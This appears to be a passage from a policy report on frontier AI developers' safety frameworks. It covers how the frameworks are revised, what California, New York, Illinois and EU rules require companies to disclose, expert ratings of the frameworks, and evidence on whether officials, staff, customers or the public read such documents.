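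| Justification | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks these rules address | To explain how OpenAI's practices meet those duties |
| Redactions | Not found | Not found, though the text is also the public summary of OpenAI's European framework |
| Model concerned | Not named; probably Claude Opus 4 | None in particular |
| Saved copy | PDF on Anthropic's server; METR's index | Announcement page at ConductAtlas; dated copy of the PDF not found |

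The gaps in Anthropic's entry include the trigger and the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the effective date on its cover, and the changelog explains the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons-related models came from large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It said people were more likely to get around the filters than to steal a model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

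On 22 May, eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic announced that it was applying this security standard to Claude Opus 4. The researcher who criticised the change the next day suspected that the company had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. Readers cannot confirm or refute this from the changelog, which does not mention Opus 4. If the entry had included what triggered the change and the date of the board's decision, readers could at least have told whether Anthropic chose the new rule before or after it knew the model would need the protections.

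The missing effective date in OpenAI's entry could have legal consequences. If OpenAI had released a model in the week of the announcement, a lawyer would want to know whether the company was already following the new text or still bound by the Preparedness Framework.

### What the laws would fill in

The laws require companies to supply some of these fields, but not always to the public.

| Field | California, to the public | European code, to the AI Office |
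|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Not required | Required for every update |
| Trigger | A general account of what prompts revisions | Partly covered by the reasons in the changelog |
| Summary of the change | Not required; the company publishes the whole new text | Changelog |
| Justification | Required for material changes | Required for every update |
| Redactions | Their nature and the reason, where safe to disclose | None; the office has access to the unredacted framework |
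| Model concerned | Not required for a change to the framework | Not required for a change to the framework |
| Saved copy | Not required | Access to each new version |

New York and Illinois share most of California's approach, but their registers will also provide an official list of developers. New York's office might also require copies of frameworks. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to ask for internal records, so they may be the first outsiders to establish when a company decided on a change. California's five-year retention rule covers only redacted material, not old versions.

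None of these duties clearly covers a voluntary policy that a company keeps separate from its compliance framework. Most of what is known about version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes from a changelog that Anthropic chose to write. The company's promise to record the differences between versions is part of the voluntary policy, so Anthropic can change that promise.

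## What expert reviewers find in the published frameworks

A saved copy of a framework is useful to outsiders only if the wording is specific enough that they can hold the company to it. Several groups have systematically checked the frameworks for this, and they give low marks even to the companies they rank highest.

### The record on the Seoul promise

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until 10 February 2025 to publish a framework. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then. The group gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

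Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and MiniMax were among the signatories that still had no published framework in December 2025.

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it has put the framework into practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) describes two companies' frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. The institute could not tell whether two other companies' frameworks had been implemented to that degree.

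Companies have been less faithful to their promise in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they cannot contain. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

### Sixty-five criteria and a median of 18%

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how frameworks change, calls a December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues the most thorough assessment to date. The Stelling study continues a series of ratings that SaferAI, a research nonprofit, began in 2024.

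Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets fully, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Promises to do something score higher than statements that a company "may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The study did not cover system cards, which do not set out standing commitments.

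One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept for each kind of danger. xAI set its limit for misuse at an attack using weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, that killed over a hundred people or did more than $1 billion of damage. It set no limit for loss of control, so it scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

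Meta scored 75%, higher than xAI, although its wording was less exact. For each danger it covered, Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Companies score higher on this criterion if they set a limit for every danger in their framework, which was easier for Meta because its framework covered fewer dangers. An outsider would still find xAI's limit easier to apply.

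Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 50% in any of the four groups. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None set a proper numerical standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past a filter succeed.

Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest score on each criterion, using the usual weights, and found that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally. If Larkspur scored 90% on thresholds and 10% on audits, and a rival scored 10% and 50%, their overall scores would be 50% and 30%. A company that copied the better practice on each would score 70%.

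Every practice behind the 54% figure already appears in some company's framework, which is a good answer to the complaint that reviewers ask for the impossible. But no company has promised all of them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

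Companies could improve most in governance, where the median score is 20% but a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but only one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had a formal risk committee of managers. For analysing risks and setting limits, combining the best practices would bring a company to only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods.

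The frameworks look weaker when reviewers score the strength of the promises instead of counting them. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting. xAI was one of four companies that scored 50%, although it had written only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

### Seven reviewers and a letter grade

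The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and relies more on individual judgement. The institute assembled a panel of seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies international governance. They worked from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They graded each company's safety framework using four indicators, which they could weight as they chose. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

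The institute took these four indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, so any agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated groups would be. The table compares the two assessments and adds the earlier grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, framework grade, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, framework grade, July 2026 |
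|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, but reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams, so each received a D-.

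Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the same period that it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. The grade combines both judgements, so the reviewers' comments are a better guide to whether a company would stop a dangerous project.

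The reviewers' comments often concern who has the power to stop a release. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-making authority for safety concerns. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had no defined decision-maker or oversight body. They also found few numerical thresholds at any company.

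### Whether the frameworks have become more specific

California's law took effect a month after the first version of Stelling and colleagues' study. If legal force encouraged companies to make more definite commitments, later frameworks should contain them. The best evidence so far comes from Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies.

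Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share was 78% in revisions made before the law took effect and 72% in later ones. There were too few revisions for this six-point difference to be good evidence that the law helped.

These percentages leave out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If additions count as changes, the commitments that weakened, disappeared or moved make up slightly less than half the total. Companies have been adding commitments as well as loosening them, though a new commitment may be weak.

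A promise can also become weaker without becoming vaguer, as when Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Zhu's evidence on precision mainly concerns thresholds, from which companies repeatedly removed numbers. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it replaced this comparison with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

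Two revisions after the law took effect were more encouraging. Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments in version 3.1 of its framework and weakened or removed six, while Meta strengthened 13 and weakened or removed 11. In June 2026, however, xAI strengthened ten commitments and weakened, removed or moved 24. The Future of Life Institute found that leading companies had published fuller frameworks that sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. On this evidence, the frameworks have expanded since the law took effect but have not generally become more specific.

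Readers who relied on companies' own summaries would have missed much of this. Zhu examined eight revisions for which companies had published some account of their changes. For 64% of the changes, the account did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in which direction. Even when Zhu counted a mention of the general subject as disclosure, 30% of the changes were undisclosed. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes failed to identify 57% of the 42 changes Zhu found, so the missing promise about fine-tuned models was one of many omissions.

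Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, they classified 78% and 77% of changes as weakenings, compared with 85% under Zhu's own codes. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but most changes were weakenings in all three sets of codes. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study, which is another reason for human researchers to repeat the work, and Zhu has released the quoted passages and codes so that they can.

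The revisions also make older scores out of date. Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Zhu warns that a score for a replaced framework "measures a promise the developer no longer makes". SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Before citing a score, it helps to check which version it covers.

### What a score can show

A high score is evidence that a framework covers the important subjects in enough detail for an outsider to check, but not that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

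A score also does not show that a rule is strict enough. If Larkspur raised its biology threshold from a twofold advantage to a threefold one, its score for having a numerical threshold would stay the same, even though it could release a more dangerous model without extra safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot detect when a precise threshold is set too high.

Checking whether companies keep their promises takes access that most reviewers lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside compliance checks are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public and standardised external audits are lacking. Illinois's audits should provide some evidence of compliance from 2028, but they will not cover the quality of a framework, so readers will still need someone to assess the wording.

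Critics can fairly object that this method favours good drafting, since a careful company with a brief framework may score lower than a careless company with a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, which Stelling and colleagues regard as part of the accountability a framework should provide. On some criteria, they also give credit for independent auditing, which can make up for less definite promises.

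Their reply is convincing if a framework is meant to let outsiders hold a company to account, but less so if it mainly helps staff develop methods that may soon change. Stelling and colleagues make this distinction themselves and conclude that current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability. California's law treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, but the definite promises that would raise a company's score also increase its legal risk.

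Another objection is that the reviewers chose the standards, since three of the study's six authors helped write the paper that supplied its criteria. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind. The study discloses this connection, but a reader could reasonably give G42's score less weight.

Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to grading only the frameworks. They have also published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, with the passages behind each score, so critics can challenge particular judgements.

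Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, complained that the institute's approach did not suit the way it develops AI. It releases open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but got no answer to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's complaint is reasonable for some safeguards, since a company cannot monitor every use of a model that runs on other people's computers. But it got an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one by June 2026, though it had promised at Seoul to do so.

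## Whether officials, staff, customers and the public read them

Expert reviewers read frameworks closely because grading them is their job. Companies post them on their own websites without publishing how many people open them, and there seems to be no published survey of whether officials, employees, customers or the public have read one. Most of the evidence about other readers therefore comes from similar documents. It suggests that a few specialists will read a framework carefully and nearly everyone else will rely on what those specialists write.

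### Readers who leave a trace

People who act on a framework usually leave some record of having read it. The Midas Project had to compare passages in two OpenAI documents to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and California's lawyers cited OpenAI's internal policies when they sued the company. Academics read frameworks too. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* examines what differences between safety and compliance frameworks show about the risks companies prioritise. Its author, Maynard, spent two days drafting it with Anthropic's model Fable 5 and three more rewriting it alone.

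Such traces undercount readers, since someone who finds nothing wrong with a framework has little reason to mention it.

Government purchasing rules are another clue to whether customers read these documents. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), US agencies that buy a language model must ask the vendor for its model, system or data cards, its acceptable use policy and resources for users. The Department of Energy passed the policy on to its buyers in its *Acquisition Letter* (2026).

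However, agencies request the cards to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral, not that it is safe from catastrophic misuse. The memorandum doesn't mention risk frameworks. An agency has to decide whether the model complies, so somebody presumably reads part of the card, but they could skip the chapter on biological weapons. Agencies may also use the cards to compare bids if their criteria include this. Officials' requests for system cards are only weak evidence that they read them.

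There is even less evidence about companies' staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a survey question on whether a company's whistleblowing policy covers violations of its public safety framework. Such a policy gives employees a way to report a breach, but they can use it only if they know what the framework requires. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, and Coventry University have run an anonymous survey of staff at six leading developers. AIWI's description of the survey lists questions about barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure, but none about reading frameworks.

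### The hours a reader needs

System cards have become very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The article's companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, apparently the length of its system card.

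Frameworks are shorter. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has at least 20 pages, or about 8,000 words, assuming 400 words a page. The table gives reading times at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for non-fiction, and at half that speed, which is probably more realistic for technical material.

| Document | Words | At 240 words a minute | At 120 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | About 8,000 or more, estimated | 33 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
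| GPT-6 Astra's system card | 28,000 | 1 hour 57 minutes | 3 hours 53 minutes |
| Average system card in the collection | 30,700 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| All 22 model and system cards | 476,000 | 33 hours | 66 hours |

An interested person could read a framework over lunch. A system card takes most of a morning or longer, but few people need all of it, and a reader who knows where to look can skip the rest. In Anthropic's 122-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, tests for the most severe risks filled the last 36 pages and outside evaluations took up about two pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

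Keeping up with every company is much harder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in one week around the start of September 2026. If each had published one card of average length, reading all four at the faster speed would have taken eight and a half hours.

Comparing the cards would have taken even longer. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies run different tests and, even on the same benchmark, may give the model different tools or settings. Zvi Mowshowitz explains many of these details in his reviews, but Campsie and colleagues say these are often book-length themselves.

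### What policy specialists made of similar documents

Between July and October 2023, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people who might use AI documentation to oversee companies (*Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*). Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation. Participants first described the questions an ideal document would answer. They then chose a type of document, such as Google's model cards or Microsoft's Transparency Notes, and commented aloud while examining a completed example. Finally, they discussed how to hold companies accountable for their systems.

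The participants valued the documents but thought they served the companies' own needs more than those of the people a system might harm. They suspected that companies published documents for their most presentable models and kept quiet about the troubling ones. They also doubted that transparency alone would change much, and objected that some documents pushed responsibility for safe use onto customers.

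A lawyer complained that a model card for face recognition "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". Others wanted to know who made the important decisions and what incentives influenced them.

Frameworks answer some of these complaints. A framework names a risk and describes how the company will respond, and it usually explains who is responsible, which a technical card may not. California's compulsory transparency reports also make it harder for a company to document only its most presentable released models. The doubt about transparency is harder to answer. One participant worried that people might stop caring about a harm because they saw that it was already documented.

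The researchers handed participants the documents, so the study cannot show whether participants would have looked for them unprompted. Most participants were American. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by the technology industry. The sample may therefore have leaned towards people who thought well of companies' efforts, which makes the criticism somewhat more persuasive.

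Even willing readers may lack the information they need to interpret a test result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists while building a tool for reading test results. They asked the specialists which information was essential and which was merely helpful. The tool has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

Reuel and colleagues also applied it to more than 100,000 published results. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. If Larkspur published its 45% score without explaining how it had prompted the model, and nobody else had run the test, an official who read the full disclosure still couldn't check the score.

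### A short card against a full report

Shorter documents can help people use what they read. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the US population in age, sex and race. The test used two invented supermarket systems, one that let customers pay by face recognition and one that read number plates in the car park.

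Each participant used a short card for one system and a full report for the other. After using each document, they wrote an email recommending or opposing the system it described. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A good email made a clear recommendation and supported it with specific arguments about matters such as risks and safeguards.

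| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than developers or compliance experts wrote with the full report. The specialists' scores also rose more than the public's, by about 1.3 points compared with 1.0. Summaries may therefore be as useful to a busy regulator as to a citizen, even though the regulator can understand the full report.

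The experiment measured how well people used information about a simple product, not whether they could judge a claim about catastrophic risk. The scoring also rewarded emails for covering subjects that the card set out in separate sections. Bogucka and colleagues designed the card they tested, although blind scoring reduced the chance of bias in its favour.

The biggest difference between the supermarket report and a system card is length. Compliance experts spent just under ten minutes reading the report and writing their email. In ten minutes, a person reading 240 words a minute would finish less than a tenth of Astra's card. A summary of a system card that long would have to leave out nearly everything, whereas the experiment's card covered much the same ground as its report.

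Some participants found the card too thin. One developer suspected that something was missing from "the big picture", and others preferred the report because they needed its detail. Bogucka and colleagues recommend cards in addition to full reports. They also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

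### Staff who skim and then ask

People who work with AI systems often treat documentation as a starting point. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 21 studies of how people used such documents. It found little direct evidence that documentation improved how companies managed AI. In one of the studies, many practitioners looked at a document briefly and then sought answers in meetings. In another, user interface designers often preferred to talk to the data scientists.

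Employees may be able to use a framework sensibly without reading all of it. An engineer at Larkspur could learn from a checklist, a colleague or an automated check that a model must pass a biology test before release. But an engineer who knows only the checklist may not notice if a manager has left something out of it, so someone has to know the original rule well enough to object.

Reading a document also doesn't guarantee that people know how to respond. Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment in which 23 practitioners considered an AI project, some of them with documentation of its data. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. Many of the others recognised the problems when the researcher pressed them, but both groups struggled to plan a response. A framework could help because it is supposed to settle the response in advance. If Larkspur's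 rule calls for filters at a twofold advantage, an engineer who notices a 2.25-fold advantage would know to add them.

### What older disclosure rules suggest

Researchers have counted the readers of several older kinds of document. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Loughran and McDonald used server logs from EDGAR, the public database where US companies file reports for investors. After removing requests that appeared to come from software, they found that investors requested the average company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it was filed.

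Specialists are among the main readers of both annual reports and frameworks. The average of 28 readers per annual report includes many obscure companies, and large AI developers probably attract more attention. It also misses investors who get the same information from a commercial data service. But 28 readers may be enough for an annual report, because an investor who spots a problem can sell shares and move the price, whereas a researcher who spots a weak safeguard in a framework has to persuade somebody else to act.

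Consumers read contracts even less. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read no more than a small part.

This is probably the best guide to how ordinary customers will treat a framework. If anything, they have less reason to read it, since a licence sets out what the buyer must accept, while a framework mostly describes what the company will do. The finding applies poorly to researchers and regulators, who don't come across these documents while buying something. A small share of customers can also be a large number of people. If Larkspur had ten million customers and one in a thousand opened its framework, it would have 10,000 readers, far more than it needs for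 someone to notice a broken promise, provided any of them understood the framework.

Policy reports are the closest comparison in form. In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (2014), Doemeland and Trevino studied reports the Bank published between 2008 and 2012. More than 31% had never been downloaded, and about 13% had been downloaded at least 250 times. Almost 87% had never been cited.

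These were long, specialised documents meant to influence policy, which suggests that putting a document on a serious subject online does not guarantee readers. Some reports probably reached readers by email or on paper, which the download count would miss. The Bank published many hundreds of reports, while only about a dozen companies have frameworks. A leading developer's framework is therefore unlikely to go completely unread, but a smaller company's easily could.

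Readers of EDGAR filings are also easier to count, because companies file their reports in one official place. AI companies, by contrast, hold the visitor logs for their own frameworks. If New York or Illinois hosted copies on a state website, officials could publish how often they were downloaded. Officials would have to decide how to treat automated visits, because AI systems now fetch documents both on their own schedules and at a person's request. Excluding all automated visits could leave out people who asked a chatbot to read a framework.

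### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these are typical. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail because people do not read the information, cannot understand it or do not use it. Each disclosure tends to be too long, and people receive too many. Simplifying one form does not remove the others or make a complicated decision simple.

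Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it seems to cost the government little and almost nobody opposes it. One of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed about AI likewise called data transparency "the least controversial thing" that policymakers and civil society could ask for. In California, a bill centred on disclosure succeeded after a more demanding one had failed, which fits this account.

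If their argument applies to frameworks, the public and most customers will ignore the documents, and lawmakers will respond to disappointing results by asking for more detail, which will make the documents harder to read.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise disclosures meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar choices, such as which mortgage to take or whether to have an operation. Readers of an AI risk framework do not have to choose anything. California's law also binds a large developer to its framework even if no customer has read it. Somebody still has to notice a breach, but that could be a single official or employee.

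### Why a few readers might be enough

Defenders of disclosure make two arguments about small audiences, and the evidence supports one better than the other. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made the first in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If enough customers compare terms and a company cannot tell which ones do, it has to offer everyone good terms. Suppose 10% of Larkspur's business customers read its framework and refuse to buy models without biology filters. If Larkspur sells all its customers the same model, it may add filters for everyone to keep that 10%.

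This works only if readers account for enough sales to influence sellers. The study of software licences was partly a test of this idea, and the one or two shoppers in a thousand who read the licences were too few to put much pressure on sellers. Corporate customers may read more, but there is no evidence that many choose a model based on its framework.

The second argument is that frameworks need only a few skilled readers, as long as those readers can make a company pay attention. A state lawyer can sue, and a journalist can reach thousands of people who would never open the original. A rival can use a competitor's weak safeguard to win customers. In the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a small group's reading of one clause reached the press and drew a public answer from OpenAI.

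Public disclosure may also improve a company's safeguards even if nobody reads it. A company that has to describe its safeguards must first decide what they are, and it may fix a weakness before having to admit to it. Several of the proposals that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed rest on the idea that developers who have to justify their choices in writing will make them more carefully.

In one study, Wikipedia communities that documented an AI system together made better-informed decisions about its design. But in other studies, developers copied text from documents about different systems, left questions blank or wrote only what was useful to themselves. Some developers who identified a problem had no power over deadlines and could not act on it.

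Writing for the public can also make a company less candid. Kawakami and colleagues heard the complaint in interviews that company lawyers discourage staff from describing possible harms, because admitting knowledge of a harm could make the company liable. A similar fear might lead Larkspur to replace a numerical threshold with the vaguer phrase "substantial help". Publication would then improve Larkspur's legal drafting more than its safeguards. Zhu's study gives no clear sign that legal force has made companies' promises stronger.

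### How the predictions hold up for each group

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies poorly to officials, because a government can pay someone to read. If ten companies each published four system cards of average length in a year, one official reading at the slower speed could finish them in about 171 hours, or four to five working weeks. Reading the frameworks as well would add little time. Checking whether the documents were true would take far longer and require access to the companies.

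For officials, it matters whether reading the frameworks is anyone's job. New York and the EU have staff who could read them, but California's law doesn't assign anyone to do so. The state's Attorney General clearly reads companies' promises when preparing a lawsuit, but by then something has usually gone wrong.

Some staff draft the framework, others run the tests it promises, and many more probably know only the parts that affect their work. *Call on AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that employees are often the first people able to spot a dangerous development and may be the only ones. A few well-informed employees could therefore matter more than thousands of outside readers. It is unknown whether companies have such employees in the right places.

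Customers probably vary more in whether they read the frameworks. A hospital that builds a medical tool on Larkspur's model wants to know whether the model gives bad advice about drugs. A framework about pathogens and cyberattacks may not cover that, so the hospital will probably find the system card more useful. But customers may depend more on the written text than employees do. Employees can skim a document and then ask the people who wrote it, which Winecoff and Bogen note is difficult or impossible for a team at another company.

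Large customers also have power over what companies write. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations often neglected documentation unless a law required it or a client asked for it. A government department that made a clear framework a condition of purchase could influence a developer even if only one person in the department read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that people rarely read or use disclosures almost certainly holds for individual customers.

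They are probably right about the wider public too, at least for the original documents. Most people will hear about a framework only if a journalist reports that a company has broken or weakened it. This is not necessarily a failure, since few people read food safety inspections in full either, and many would still want a newspaper to report a serious hygiene problem. But the public then learns about the cases that make good stories, and a company that leaves a vague rule unchanged for three years is unlikely to make the news.

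The best support for the idea that a few readers are enough comes from specialists. Watchdogs, academics and bloggers have found dropped promises that companies left out of their own summaries, and journalists have reported some of these findings to a larger audience. Rivals also have reason to read the disclosures. Anthropic needs to know what its competitors have published because its promises to delay depend partly on their safeguards.

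These readers are few, and the same names keep appearing. Some depend on donations or work largely alone, so losing one or two could leave a noticeable gap. They concentrate on the most prominent companies, and companies that publish more give their critics more material to examine. Campsie and colleagues identify Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first xAI model with an extensive model card. Before then, critics could fault xAI for publishing so little but had few test results to examine.

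### Summaries for people who will not read the original

If most people depend on summaries, it matters who writes them. Companies already write some, but Zhu's findings about how companies describe their own revisions give readers reason to be careful with company summaries.

Outsiders offer several alternatives. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades can be understood in seconds, but they combine so many judgements that readers cannot tell which promises a company has kept. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of a model's documentation onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. Their collection had 28 cards, and they invite visitors to its website to compare models, assess their safety evidence and find gaps in companies' reporting. The entry for GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability score of 99 and a description of its mathematical ability. This gives newcomers a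 quick idea of what the model can do, but the score doesn't show whether its developer followed a framework.

AI models can now summarise a framework for anyone who asks, in as much detail as the reader wants. They can also help specialists such as Maynard and Zhu, who both used Anthropic's models to study frameworks. A person who wants to know what changed between two versions could get an answer in a minute instead of comparing 40 pages. But the model might overlook a missing promise, and its developer might be the company whose framework it is summarising. A reader who asks for the exact passages behind each answer can check the important answers.

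Different readers also need different summaries, so Reuel and colleagues built separate views for research and policy. For example, each kind of reader would ask a different question about Larkspur's decision to raise its biology threshold nine days before releasing a model.

| Reader | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| State official | Would the old rule have required safeguards? | Yes. The model gave a 2.25-fold advantage, and the old threshold was twofold. |
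| Larkspur employee | Can we release this model without filters? | Only if the new rule is already in force. |
| Business customer | Does the model come with biology filters? | No, so the customer may need to add its own. |
| Member of the public | Did Larkspur loosen its rule before the release? | Yes, nine days before. |

Each answer takes a few seconds to read, but somebody first has to find the old threshold, the two test scores and the date of the change. The official could demand the records in an investigation, but an outsider writing a public summary would need a saved copy of the old framework and a source for the scores.
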